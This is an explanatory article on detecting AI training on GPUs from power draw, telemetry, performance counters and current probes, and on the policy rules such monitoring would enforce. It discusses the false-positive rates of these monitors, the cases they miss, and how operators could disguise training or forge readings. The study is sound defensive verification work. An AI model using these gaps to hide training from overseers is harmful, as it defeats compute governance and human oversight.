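# Distinguishing AI training from other computation by inspecting workloads

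## Training, inference and other work on a graphics chip

Workload inspection is the attempt to determine what kind of computation a chip is performing without reading the program or its data. The most important distinction for AI policy is between training and inference. Training adjusts the weights of a neural network (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) to improve its performance. Inference runs a finished network on new inputs without changing the weights. Several proposals for governing AI would restrict training and permit inference, so enforcing them would require a way to tell whether a chip is training a network, running inference, or doing other work such as rendering a game or modelling the weather.

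### Why one chip does all of these jobs

The chip is usually a graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers first built GPUs to draw pictures, which means repeating one short calculation with different numbers to find the colour of each of millions of pixels. A GPU therefore has thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time, whereas an ordinary processor has a few fast ones. Each of the GPU's units can multiply two numbers and add the product to a third in one tick of the chip's clock.

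A simulation of air flow similarly repeats one calculation over millions of cells of air. So does a neural network, where most of the computing time goes to multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Recent GPUs have extra units, called tensor cores, that multiply whole small matrices at once. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026), a set of study notes, quotes a description of the modern AI chip as "a bunch of compute cores that specialize in matmul" (matrix multiplication) with fast memory alongside.

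Gaming cards and data-centre chips have similar designs. TU Berlin's *GPU Architecture for the Programmer* lists 16,384 basic arithmetic units on NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card, and 16,896 on its H100, a data-centre chip for AI. According to the course page, these counts are a poor guide to speed, which also depends on clock rate and on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move numbers in and out of its memory. Data-centre chips also have much faster links to one another, which the largest training runs need. But both chips can train networks and run simulations, so knowing what hardware somebody owns reveals very little about what they are computing.

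### One training step

A training run repeats one cycle, called the training step, thousands or millions of times. A language model, for example, is a network trained this way to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text.

In the forward pass, the chip feeds a batch of text through the network's layers. Each layer multiplies its input by its own matrix of weights and passes the result on. The last layer produces predictions, and the program compares them with the real next tokens and reduces the difference to a single number, the loss. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and calculates a gradient for each weight, which measures how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Finally, the optimizer update uses the gradients to write new values to the weights, moving each slightly in the direction that should lower the loss, and the next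 batch begins.

The costs are fairly predictable. In many kinds of layer the forward pass takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP, meaning single additions or multiplications) per weight, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. For a language model that is one multiplication and one addition for each weight and each token. The backward pass costs about double. A short programming tutorial, *Backward Pass*, shows why: every matrix multiplication on the way forward requires two on the way back, one to find the gradients of the layer's own weights and one to find the gradients that the layer before it needs. Two operations forward and four back make six, which gives a rule of thumb:

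training computation ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A model with one billion weights that trains on one trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The ratio behind the rule varies. Epoch AI puts it at about 1:1 for a network's first layer when batches are large, since no earlier layer needs gradients. It can reach 3:1 in the other layers of some networks trained on small batches, where the computation for the weight update is spread over few examples.

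The update accounts for little of the arithmetic but is easy to notice. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current that an NVIDIA H200, another data-centre GPU, drew while it trained and ran seventeen language models. They found that the update does more than any other phase to make training recognisable. They attribute this to memory bandwidth, because the chip moves many numbers during the update but does little work on each, so its power dips briefly. Training also takes far more memory than inference on the same network, because the chip must keep the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them.

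Training uses more energy per token than inference because the backward pass adds operations, which flip more transistors. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, treat this as a physical constraint on anyone who wants to hide training. But an outside observer does not know how many tokens the chip processed, and inference on three times as much text takes about as much arithmetic as training. The extra energy is therefore useful only in combination with other evidence, such as its pattern over time.

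### Inference, games and simulations

Inference with a language model has two phases. During prefill, the chip can process all of the prompt's tokens together in large matrix multiplications, because they are all available at the start. This is almost the same computation as the forward pass of a training step. During decode, the chip generates the answer one token at a time. It has to fetch the weights from memory again for each new token and does relatively little arithmetic with them, so memory bandwidth usually limits the speed. Neither phase has a backward pass or an optimizer update.

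A game also runs in a cycle. For each frame, the GPU uses the objects' positions and the player's viewpoint to calculate what is visible and the colour of each pixel. It typically repeats this dozens of times a second. The amount of work varies with the scene and the player's actions.

A scientific simulation advances a physical system in small time steps. At each step, the chip calculates how neighbouring particles or cells act on each other and stores their new state. Of the other jobs, simulation has the rhythm most like that of training, because both can repeat an almost identical cycle for days and overwrite a large body of stored numbers each time. TU Berlin notes that memory limits most scientific work more than arithmetic does. The same is true of the optimizer update in training.

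No single trait distinguishes training from other work on a graphics chip. Prefill and a demanding game can keep a chip as busy as training does, simulations are as regular, and decode depends on memory as heavily as the update does. But training repeats the whole sequence of forward pass, backward pass and update, which the other jobs ordinarily don't. Rahman and Tajdari's collection includes still other jobs, such as cryptocurrency mining, video processing and 3D rendering.

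### The rules that need an answer

Policymakers care about training computation because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Such a rule relies on developers to tell the truth. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to check their reports. Specialised AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in their memory, and inspectors would later compare the snapshots with the developer's own training records.

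Shavit points out a gap in the plan. The same chips do other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and Shavit saw "no straightforward way" to determine whether a given chip was training a network and so should be saving snapshots. Until someone found one, some chips would have to stay outside the scheme. Its guarantee would then cover only the chips whose owners had opened them to monitoring, which is a serious weakness in a scheme meant to catch people who break the rules.

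*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power, verify the identity of large customers and classify their workloads. Providers would use information that many of them already collect for billing and maintenance: how many chips a customer has, for how long, how much power the chips draw and how much data passes between them. The paper judges this "likely feasible" for large-scale training and inference. However, the proposal is aimed at customers with tens of thousands of chips, and that scale alone reveals a good deal about a customer's work before anyone examines measurements such as power draw.

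*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most restrictive of these proposals. Its draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The ban on further training of existing models would begin at 10²³ FLOP. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be kept in a declared facility open to inspectors. Monitoring there would first establish whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones.

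Existing AI services could continue under this treaty, but that depends on a judgement, dated August 2025 in the draft, that running the models of that time would do little to bring superintelligence closer. Scher and colleagues accept that inference would also need controls if models could automate AI research. A monitor that can only distinguish training from inference would then be checking half of the rule.

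### Why personal devices come into it

Proposals of this kind generally exempt consumer hardware. Shavit acknowledges that people can do real harm with small models trained on gaming cards, but argues that enforcement would require surveilling citizens' own computers, which would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip threshold partly because very few individuals own that much hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposed agreements, also leaves consumer GPUs out of scope.

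The exemption is safe only as long as dangerous training needs a lot of hardware. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. They estimate that 16 H100s can do 10²² FLOP in about a week, so one H100 could do it in about four months. A limit meant to hold capability constant would then have to cover individual chips.

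Scher and colleagues conclude that, if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try. They therefore propose restricting research into more efficient training methods. If the trend continued, a government that limited training but not this research would eventually have to decide whether to monitor people's own computers.

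Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as thresholds fall, monitoring known chips will hold up better than searching for hidden ones, because inspectors watch each known chip individually, regardless of its size relative to the threshold. Their argument assumes AI accelerators in controlled facilities, so it does not apply to a gaming computer in a bedroom.

### Three separate questions

A verifier is a party, such as a regulator or a cloud provider, that wants to know what a device is running. The operator is the person or organisation that controls the device. A verifier might want to know whether the device is training a neural network, whether it is running the work its operator declared, and how much computation it has done. Discussions of monitoring tend to conflate these questions, but an answer to one may not answer the others. A student who trains a small image classifier on a gaming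 card is training a neural network, but at a scale no proposal forbids. A data centre that declares a chatbot service and also mines cryptocurrency has made a false declaration without training anything.

To recognise training, a verifier normally collects examples of training and of other work and fits a classifier to tell them apart. To check a declaration, the verifier can do without examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, fitted a model only to recordings of a GPU's permitted work and flagged whatever departed from them, using recordings of training only to test the result. This approach is attractive for steady work such as running a chatbot service, but it suits a home computer badly because the owner may install a new game at any time and would not be expected to declare it first.

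Measuring the amount of computation requires the least knowledge of the workload. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. In its simplest form, it multiplies a chip's top speed by the time it was in use and an assumed utilisation rate. Assuming full utilisation gives an upper bound, whatever the chip was running. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, or 8.5 × 10¹⁹ a day, so it would need about 117 days to reach a threshold of 10²² FLOP. An operator who used one such chip for a month cannot have crossed that threshold at that precision. The bound can rule out small users with little effort, but it cannot show whether a chip contributed to a larger run elsewhere. Above the threshold, the verifier still has to find out how much of the computation was training.

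### Counting a monitor's mistakes

A monitor is a sensor or piece of software, together with its decision rule, that raises alarms for the verifier. It usually divides the signal into windows of 5 to 60 seconds and makes one decision per window. On undisguised work, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.90% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 windows contained training, the classifier would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 28 of the other 900.

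| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows with training | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Windows without training | 28 | 872 | 900 |
| All windows | 127 | 873 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of training windows that the monitor flags, here 99 of 100. The false-positive rate is the share of windows without training that it flags, here 28 of 900. The base rate is the share of all monitored windows that contain forbidden training. All training is forbidden in this example, so the base rate is 100 in 1,000.

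Of the 127 alarms, 99 (78%) are correct. That proportion depends heavily on the base rate, the share of windows that contain training, which depends on what operators run rather than on the monitor. In Rahman and Tajdari's own tests, where training made up a large share of the runs, more than 97% of alarms were correct. If only 10 windows in 1,000 contained training, the same monitor would catch nearly all of them but also raise about 30 false alarms, so three in four alarms would be wrong. Heim and colleagues had this kind of problem in mind when they warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high for a system that reports customers to a regulator.

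## Deciding what counts as training in games, simulations and AI applications

To calculate a detection rate or a false-positive rate, somebody must first label every window as "training" or "not training". Most windows are easy to label, but some games train a small network while rendering, phones have trained keyboard models overnight, and some data-centre chips spend weeks generating text for a training run without computing a gradient. Whoever builds a monitor has to label such cases before choosing a sensor, because the labels determine what the classifier learns and what counts as a mistake.

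Researchers already label borderline workloads differently. Rahman and Tajdari counted 42 runs of LoRA fine-tuning as training, although LoRA leaves the network's original weights unchanged. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated the power draw of a whole facility and classified a job that only computes gradients as non-training. Yet a phone that computes gradients for a company's server does this same job, and most people would say it is helping to train a model.

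Three definitions of training are worth testing on the hard cases. A chip might count as training if it changes a network's weights, if it runs a backward pass, or if it is part of a run that uses more than a set amount of computation.

### Any change of weights

Changing weights is the ordinary meaning of training, and it covers a surprising amount of what people do on their own devices.

One example is neural radiance caching, a technique for lighting games realistically. Following a ray of light as it bounces between surfaces takes time, so the game stops most rays early and uses a small neural network to estimate the light from the rest of the path. In *Real-time Neural Radiance Caching for Path Tracing*, Müller, Rousselle and colleagues (2021) trained the network during play, because one trained in advance would struggle with scenes missing from its training data. For each frame, their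 program follows a small fraction of the rays (typically under 3%) a little further, collects 65,536 training examples from them and performs four training steps with Adam, an optimizer also common in language-model training. At 60 frames a second, this makes 240 complete training steps a second. A network that starts from scratch is good enough to use after about eight frames, or 70 milliseconds.

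NVIDIA has since put a radiance cache into RTX Remix, its toolkit for modernising old games, and into a demo of *Half-Life 2* that anyone who owns the game can download. The cache trains on the player's session while the game runs, so anyone who plays the demo with this feature on is training neural networks, probably without knowing it.

Phones also train models. Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stays on many people's devices. In the system that Google used for years for Gboard, its Android keyboard, a server sent the current model to several thousand phones. Each phone trained its copy on what its owner had typed and returned only the change in weights, and the server averaged these changes to update the shared model. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes models with 2.4 to 6.4 million weights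 and typical rounds of at least 6,500 phones. According to *Applied Federated Learning* (2018), which covers the keyboard's query suggestions, phones trained only when idle, charging and on an unmetered connection, typically at night. The original design of Apple's Personal Voice, which reads typed text aloud in the user's own voice, also trained overnight. The device fine-tuned a voice model on 150 recorded sentences while it was charging and locked. A monitor that flagged heavy overnight computation as suspicious would have flagged both systems.

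Google has now moved the training from phones to servers. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones encrypt and upload their data, and servers train on it inside protected hardware that hides it even from the people running the job. In one run of the older system, 8.5 million phones computed gradients over 38 days for a Japanese language model. With the new system, 17.8 million uploads arrived in about six days, and the phones computed no gradients. A phone's owner would notice no difference, but a monitor on the phone would detect training only with the older system.

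Hobbyists who fine-tune models on gaming cards mostly use LoRA, for instance to teach an image generator a drawing style. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains newly added ones, so the definition of training has to include added weights or it would miss the most popular kind of home training.

Test-time training is harder to accommodate. In this method, a finished model takes a few gradient steps on the user's question, or on similar examples, before it answers, and may then discard the changes. In some experimental designs, part of the network's short-term memory is a small set of weights that the model updates by gradient steps as it reads. These models cannot answer a question without changing weights, so a law that permitted inference but forbade every weight change would contradict itself when applied to them.

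Narrowing the definition of training to lasting changes would exempt test-time training whose results are discarded, and the radiance cache, which keeps adapting to the player's current scene. However, it would also exempt the phones in Google's older system, which don't need their altered copies once they have sent the difference to the server, where the lasting change happens. A regulator would most want to include cases like this, in which many devices contribute to one shared model.

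### A backward pass

The backward pass is more promising to measure because it requires extra arithmetic and memory. However, defining training by the backward pass would exclude some training and include some work unrelated to neural networks.

Some published methods use only forward passes but are still training by any sensible definition. Zeroth-order methods shift all the weights slightly in a random direction, measure the loss, do the same in the opposite direction, and then move the weights whichever way lowered the loss. Evolution strategies compare more random variants of the weights. Neither needs to store intermediate results for a backward pass, so both can run in about as much memory as inference. They learn slowly because each comparison yields very little information about what may be billions of weights, so most large models are trained in other ways.

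Reinforcement learning creates a bigger gap, because leading developers rely on it heavily. A language model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is ordinary decode and often takes up most of the run. Developers may also use separate groups of chips to write the attempts and to adjust the weights, so a chip in the writing group runs only inference and never computes a gradient. The same chip could produce the same text for paying customers, so whether it is taking part in training depends on where the text goes next.

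Every day, many weather services run a computation that closely resembles the backward pass in AI training. To find the best starting point for a forecast, they run the weather model forward, measure how far it departs from recent observations and then work backwards through the same time steps to calculate how much each starting value contributed to the error. This method, called 4D-Var, uses the same mathematics as the backward pass but corrects temperatures and winds instead of weights.

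One job that Kimpson and colleagues simulated runs the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer update, then throws the updated weights away. Three classifiers that perfectly separated ordinary training from ordinary inference, each set to a false-positive rate of 1%, flagged this job as training every time. This was inevitable because the simulation generated the job's power readings in the same way as those of real training. But outside the simulation too, any classifier that uses only power readings must treat two jobs with identical readings alike. A faster sensor wouldn't help, because the chip really does perform the update before discarding it.

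Four other jobs that were not training by the study's labels also set off the classifiers, in at least 97% of traces:

- the job that only computes gradients;
- a non-AI program that repeats a cycle shaped like a training step;
- a power controller that swings regularly between two levels;
- inference requests that arrive in regular bursts.

Kimpson and colleagues made some of these by altering their model of training only slightly, so the 97% does not indicate how often such work would occur in a real data centre. It does show that the classifiers had learned to recognise a timing pattern. The researchers conclude that a detection shows a workload follows a training-like schedule, but not whether anyone is training a model.

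### A threshold of computation

A threshold easily excludes the harmless personal cases. Müller and colleagues' lighting network has only about 25,000 weights. By the rule of six operations per weight and example, training it takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP a frame, or 2 × 10¹⁵ an hour at 60 frames a second. A player would have to play continuously for more than 500 years to reach 10²² FLOP, the lowest threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The models that Google's phones helped train were also small. Daly and colleagues have so far trained models of up to 10 million weights with the new system, and by the same rule a model of that size would have to process about 170 trillion tokens to reach 10²² FLOP.

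Home fine-tuning also falls well below the treaty's lowest threshold. LoRA needs about four operations per weight and token instead of six, because it doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights themselves, though the chip still has to pass gradients through them to reach the added weights in earlier layers. Fine-tuning a model of seven billion weights on ten million tokens therefore takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly 1/36,000 of the threshold. A gaming card that sustained 50 trillion operations a second would finish in about an hour and a half.

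But a monitor divides that hour and a half into nearly 190 windows of 30 seconds, and every one contains real training. A threshold applies to a whole run, which may last months and involve thousands of chips (adding up the computation of many devices is a separate problem). The monitor can't tell from a single window whether the run will end after ninety minutes or continue for months.

The rule also has to specify which operations to count. Suppose a reinforcement-learning run trains once on every attempt the model writes. For each token, writing takes about two operations per weight and training takes six, so writing accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic, even if it takes most of the time. If the trainer discards most attempts as uninformative, writing's share is much higher. A threshold that counted only the training steps would then miss most of the computation that went into the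 model.

### Games and simulations that look like training

Some work resembles training without meeting any of these definitions. On a gaming computer, a monitor can no longer treat activity in the tensor cores, the GPU's units for matrix multiplication, as a sign of AI development, because games now use neural networks too. With NVIDIA's DLSS (Deep Learning Super Sampling), a game draws only some of the pixels and frames the player sees, and neural networks generate the rest. NVIDIA says that with DLSS 4.5, AI can draw 23 of every 24 pixels on the screen.

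DLSS 5, which NVIDIA released in September 2026 with the basketball game *NBA 2K27*, also runs a network on every frame that the game engine produces, to make lighting and materials more realistic. Peddie, in *DLSS 5 moves AI into rendering*, describes the network as a diffusion transformer, a type also common in AI image generation. NVIDIA trained it beforehand, so the player's computer only runs inference, though it does so very regularly. NVIDIA reports 370 frames a second for the game on an RTX 5090 at 4K resolution. Peddie points out that this figure includes frame generation, which multiplies the frame rate by six, implying that the game engine itself produces about 62 frames a second.

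A heavy matrix computation that recurs 62 times a second could be mistaken for the training of a small network on one card, which can also run at dozens of steps a second. It is much less likely to be mistaken for a large training run, because in Kimpson and colleagues' model, thousands of synchronized chips complete roughly one training step a second. Frame cycles are therefore mainly a difficulty for monitoring personal devices. They normally lack a backward pass and an update, but a game that also used a radiance cache would have both.

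Like training, scientific simulations repeat the same steps steadily and write heavily to memory, but the two used to differ in number format. Many simulations need 64-bit numbers to keep rounding errors from building up, whereas neural networks can use 16 bits or fewer, and chip makers have put most of their recent effort into the shorter formats. Emulation is now reducing this difference. In the Ozaki scheme, software splits each 64-bit number into several short pieces, multiplies the pieces on the chip's low-precision matrix units and adds up the products to recover the precision it needs. A chemistry program that works this way can keep those units busy for days. Activity in a chip's 64-bit units would still be good evidence of a simulation, but its absence would do little to rule one out.

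### Arithmetic intensity

Prefill and large batches make inference itself look like training. The standard way to compare such workloads is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte that it moves to or from its main memory:

arithmetic intensity = operations performed ÷ bytes moved

A layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 34 million bytes. During decode for a single user, the chip fetches the whole table and performs one multiplication and one addition with each weight, or about 34 million operations. The intensity, meaning operations per byte moved, is therefore about 1. During prefill of a 1,000-token prompt, the chip fetches the table once and uses it for all 1,000 tokens. It performs a thousand times as many operations but moves only about 50% more bytes, for the tokens' inputs and outputs, so the intensity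 rises to roughly 670. A standard H100 can perform about 300 16-bit operations in the time it takes to move one byte, so memory limits the speed when the intensity is well below 300, and arithmetic limits it when the intensity is well above 300.

Serving many users at once raises intensity, as a long prompt does, because the chip applies each weight it fetches to many inputs. Training also tends to have a high intensity because it works on large batches. One possible test is to flag any workload whose intensity falls within the range found in training.

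Rahman and Tajdari tried this on an H100 NVL. They measured ordinary training to establish the range, then ran 286 configurations of other work, varying the model, batch size and number format. Of these, 101 (35.3%) fell inside the training range.

| Type of work | Configurations | Compared with training |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model prefill | 115 | Almost the same intensity at 32-bit precision |
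| Image classifiers (convolutional networks) | 95 | Enter the range as batches grow |
| Language-model decode | 30 | Limited by memory |
| Image classifiers (vision transformers) | 19 | Enter the range with a single image |
| Models stored with fewer bits per number | 18 | Intensity shifts although the task is the same |
| Forward pass of an image classifier alone | 9 | Same forward computation, without backward pass or update |

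The 35.3% depends on which cases Rahman and Tajdari chose, so it does not estimate how often a monitor would raise false alarms. They deliberately chose corner cases, all neural networks and many small by current standards. They also took the training range from 32-bit training, while developers mostly train large models in shorter number formats. Still, the overlap is large enough to rule out intensity as a test on its own, and more careful measurement would not remove it, since the computations themselves are so similar.

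Training can also fall outside the range. Müller and colleagues note that arithmetic in a network grows with the square of its width, while memory traffic grows only in proportion to the width. Narrow networks like theirs are therefore limited first by memory bandwidth, unless the programmer keeps intermediate results in the small, fast memory on the chip. A monitor that checked only for high arithmetic intensity could miss the training of small networks.

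Rahman and Tajdari's classifier first finds jobs whose average power and utilisation resemble those of training. It then separates these jobs by how they change over time, such as how regularly their power rises and falls. The second step helps distinguish training from steady prefill, which may be as intense but normally lacks training's cycle. It helps less when inference is also cyclical. Kimpson and colleagues warn that servers dedicated to prefill, or a large batch of test questions that a company runs through its model overnight, may produce a training-like cycle.

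### Which definitions a physical signal can follow

Power, memory use and similar readings can reveal a pattern of work, so they best suit a physical definition, in which a chip is training while it repeats a forward pass, a backward pass and an update. That covers the ordinary training of large models, most fine-tuning and LoRA. It also covers a radiance cache, although the signal may be faint. Training Müller and colleagues' cache and using it for lighting adds about 2.6 milliseconds to a frame that may take up to 16.6, so most of what a sensor picks up still comes from the rest of the game's work. The definition omits forward-only training methods and the chips that generate text for reinforcement learning, and a regulator who adopts it should be aware of these gaps.

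Compute accounting can show that a small user has too little compute to be a concern. But a training run can span many chips and days, so the verifier has to use records to find its full size.

Readings from the chip cannot show a computation's purpose, including whether somebody kept the updated weights, whether a phone's gradients went to a server, or whether a model's answers went to customers or back into its own training. Other evidence can sometimes show this. In Google's new system, for example, a phone uploads its data only if the program that will process it appears in a public log, so outsiders can read what the training job is supposed to do.

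Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate counts windows containing no training that their classifier labeled as training. A hobbyist's ninety minutes of LoRA would not add to it, because LoRA is training. But to a regulator who forbids only runs above 10²² FLOP, all 190 alarms would be false. Almost all training on personal devices is harmless, so the share of alarms there that don't reveal a forbidden run will depend less on the classifier's accuracy than on how many people fine-tune models at home and how many games train networks while they run.

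## Choosing which signals to measure

A verifier who adopts the physical definition of training has to detect the cycle of training steps from outside the program. The options range from readings that NVIDIA chips already report to a coil clamped around a power cable. They differ in what they reveal, how fast they work, how much they cost and who could falsify the readings.

### What causes the signature

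Power dips during the optimizer update because the update does little arithmetic for the amount of data it moves. With Adam, the chip keeps four numbers for each weight it trains: the weight, its gradient, and running averages of past gradients and of their squares. The update reads all four, performs about a dozen operations and writes three numbers back. At four bytes per number, it moves 28 bytes, so its arithmetic intensity is about 0.4 operations per byte. An H100 needs about 300 to keep its arithmetic units busy, so most of them wait for data during the update and use less power.

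For a model with eight billion weights, the update moves 224 gigabytes, which takes an H200 about 47 milliseconds at its top memory speed of 4.8 terabytes a second. Gargiulo and Kulp found that power stays fairly flat during the forward and backward passes, so even a dip this short stands out.

The dips also recur at regular intervals, because a training run normally uses batches of the same size throughout. Gargiulo and Kulp measured cycles of 1.06 to 1.24 seconds on three of the larger models when they tested gradient accumulation, in which the chip processes several small batches before each update. Chatbot users, by contrast, send requests of different lengths at irregular times.

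Finally, training uses more memory. Adam's four numbers take up 16 bytes per weight, or 128 gigabytes for the same eight-billion-weight model, before the chip has stored any intermediate results. Running the finished model with 16-bit weights takes about 16 gigabytes plus some working space. But software that serves chatbots often reserves most of a GPU's memory when it starts, so a high reading alone is weak evidence of training. Rahman and Tajdari also gave their classifier the change in memory use over the first 30 seconds and the time it took to level off.

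LoRA weakens both the dip and the memory reading, since its frozen weights need no gradients, running averages or updates. The regular cycle remains.

The table compares the main ways to pick up these effects.

| Channel | What it reveals | Readings | Cost | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in telemetry | Power, memory use, temperature, clock speeds and data traffic | About 1 a second | No measurable slowdown | Whoever controls the computer's software |
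| Performance counters, read with a profiler | Arithmetic and memory traffic of each part of a program | One set for each part | Work takes 13 to 54 times as long | Whoever controls the computer's software |
| Probe on the supply cable | Rapid changes in one GPU's current | 38,000 to 10 million a second | Equipment and a visit for each GPU | Anyone who can reach the probe |
| Smart plug | Power drawn by the whole computer | About 1 a second | One plug for each computer | Anyone who can move the plug |
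| Timed puzzles | Whether the chip or its memory is busy | On request | Power, speed or memory | An operator with a spare GPU of the same model |

### Built-in telemetry

NVIDIA's driver includes a library, NVML, that any program can use to take readings from the GPU. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine of them once a second: how busy the processor and memory each were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and memory, and the traffic in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the computer. Collecting them caused no measurable slowdown. Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides these readings, so a verifier could begin with cards that people already own.

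These readings are less detailed than they appear. For example, processor utilization measures only the share of time in which at least one program was running on the processor, not how much of the chip the program used.

A GPU's built-in power readings are incomplete and can be inaccurate. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) compared the readings from more than 70 GPUs with those from an external meter. NVIDIA says the readings are accurate to within 5 watts, but Yang and colleagues found an error of about 5%, or 35 watts on a card that draws 700. On the A100 and H100, the sensor also samples only a quarter of the running time, and the chip's power can be completely different during the rest. When they repeated one short program on an A100, the reported power ranged from 80 to 200 watts.

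The gaps matter more than the 5% error for recognising training, because a gap can hide an entire dip, while readings that are all slightly too high still show the pattern over time. NVIDIA's standard power reading on newer cards is also an average over the past second. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), which presents an external power meter, NVIDIA added an instantaneous reading to its driver in 2023, but built-in sensors still update slowly.

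This telemetry takes one reading a second, so it would miss a 47-millisecond dip anyway. Tracking a cycle requires at least two readings per cycle, which limits the telemetry to cycles longer than two seconds. Most training steps are shorter than that. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier therefore relies on levels, slow changes and the relations between readings, such as whether power and memory use rise together. These were enough to detect nearly 99% of undisguised training.

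NVML works only with NVIDIA's chips. AMD's cards have their own sensors, and a verifier would need to test those separately.

### Performance counters

GPUs can also count events inside the chip, such as the multiplications a program has performed and the bytes it has fetched. These performance counters reflect the computation much more directly than power or temperature does.

sept-usc's *Wave*, the published code for a 2026 research paper, uses them to check claims about inference. It works out from the counted arithmetic and memory traffic how large a language model is and compares the result with the size the operator claims. A cloud customer could use it to find out whether a provider had quietly substituted a smaller model. The researchers tried it on an H100 and two gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and 5080. They did not test whether it can distinguish training from inference.

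Wave reads the counters with Nsight Compute, an NVIDIA profiler that helps programmers speed up their code. The chip can count only a few kinds of event at once, so the profiler may run each small piece of a program several times. Rahman and Tajdari put the resulting overhead at 1,200 to 5,300%, so a one-minute job takes between 13 and 54 minutes. That is too slow for permanent use in a data centre, but a verifier might use a profiler for occasional spot checks.

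The profiler causes most of this delay, and there may be faster ways to read the counters. *Penrose* (Davies, 2025) proposes collecting them from users' GPUs at full speed and without new hardware, to show chip designers how people use their products. To protect users, the system adds up encrypted data from many of them, so that designers learn about the whole population and not about any one person. A verifier checking a particular computer would have to give up this protection. *ShadowScope* (2025) describes circuits that would check counters inside the GPU itself and add about 4.6% to running time, but these would need new chips.

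### A probe on the supply cable

A current probe takes measurements without using the computer's software. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, in which a changing current induces a voltage, around an H200's power cables, and Kimpson later did the same.

The coil responds only to changes faster than 34 times a second, so it cannot measure the steady level of the current or the total energy used. Total energy would be an unreliable guide to the amount of computation anyway. The coil can still register a training cycle that lasts a second, because the current into a busy GPU ripples and the strength of the ripple depends on the work the GPU is doing. Both studies calculated this strength for every 2 milliseconds of signal, and the resulting curve rises and falls with the training steps.

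Such a probe doesn't have to be especially fast. Gargiulo and Kulp ran a trial at 100 million samples a second, found little of interest at the highest frequencies and made their main recordings at 10 million. Only 1.47% of the signal's power was above about 20 kilohertz during the optimizer update, and less than 0.5% during the forward pass, the backward pass and inference. The phases differed most clearly below 200 hertz. When the researchers reduced their recordings to about 38,000 samples a second, the classifier lost only about two percentage points of accuracy.

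An ordinary sound card records 44,100 samples a second, so ordinary electronics are fast enough to take 38,000. The lower rate also makes storage manageable. At two bytes per sample, 38,000 samples a second produce about 6.6 gigabytes a day for each GPU, compared with 1.7 terabytes at 10 million samples a second. Nine telemetry readings a second produce about 3 megabytes a day.

At lower sampling rates, fluctuations too fast for the recorder can show up as slow ones that aren't there. Engineers normally filter out the fast fluctuations, but Kimpson recorded about 200,000 samples a second without a filter and estimated the resulting error. During training, the false fluctuations added at most 0.32% to the variation in the signal, but on an idle chip they could exceed the genuine variation by up to 13 times.

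Personal computers pose problems that didn't arise in these studies. A desktop card can draw up to 75 watts through its slot on the motherboard, which a probe on the power cable would miss. To measure this power too, Yang and colleagues had to mount the card upright on an extension cable and insert an extra circuit board, and their meter still missed up to 10 watts. In a laptop, the GPU usually sits on the main circuit board and has no supply cable to clamp.

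### Power at the wall or at a port

A smart plug is easier to install. Rahman and Tajdari connected one to a desktop computer with an RTX 5080 and compared its readings with the GPU's own during 49 workloads. For the 13 that were not disguised, they found:

power at the wall ≈ 0.97 × power reported by the GPU + 76 watts

Each additional watt in the GPU's power reading corresponded to roughly one additional watt at the wall. The formula was typically off by 38 watts because the plug also measures the power used by the main processor, the fans and everything else in the computer. A plug reading alone is a poor substitute for telemetry.

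Measuring power at the wall is more useful as a check on the GPU's telemetry. In ordinary AI and scientific work, the wall reading exceeded the GPU's by 68 to 80 watts. Some kinds of disguised training kept the main processor busy, which raised the difference to 180 to 230 watts. If an operator forged the GPU's readings to hide several hundred watts, the difference would be larger still. But many games also work the main processor hard, so on a home computer a large difference could easily have an innocent cause. In data centres, a verifier could also measure the power supplied to the whole facility. Kimpson and colleagues found that training across many synchronized chips can be visible at that level.

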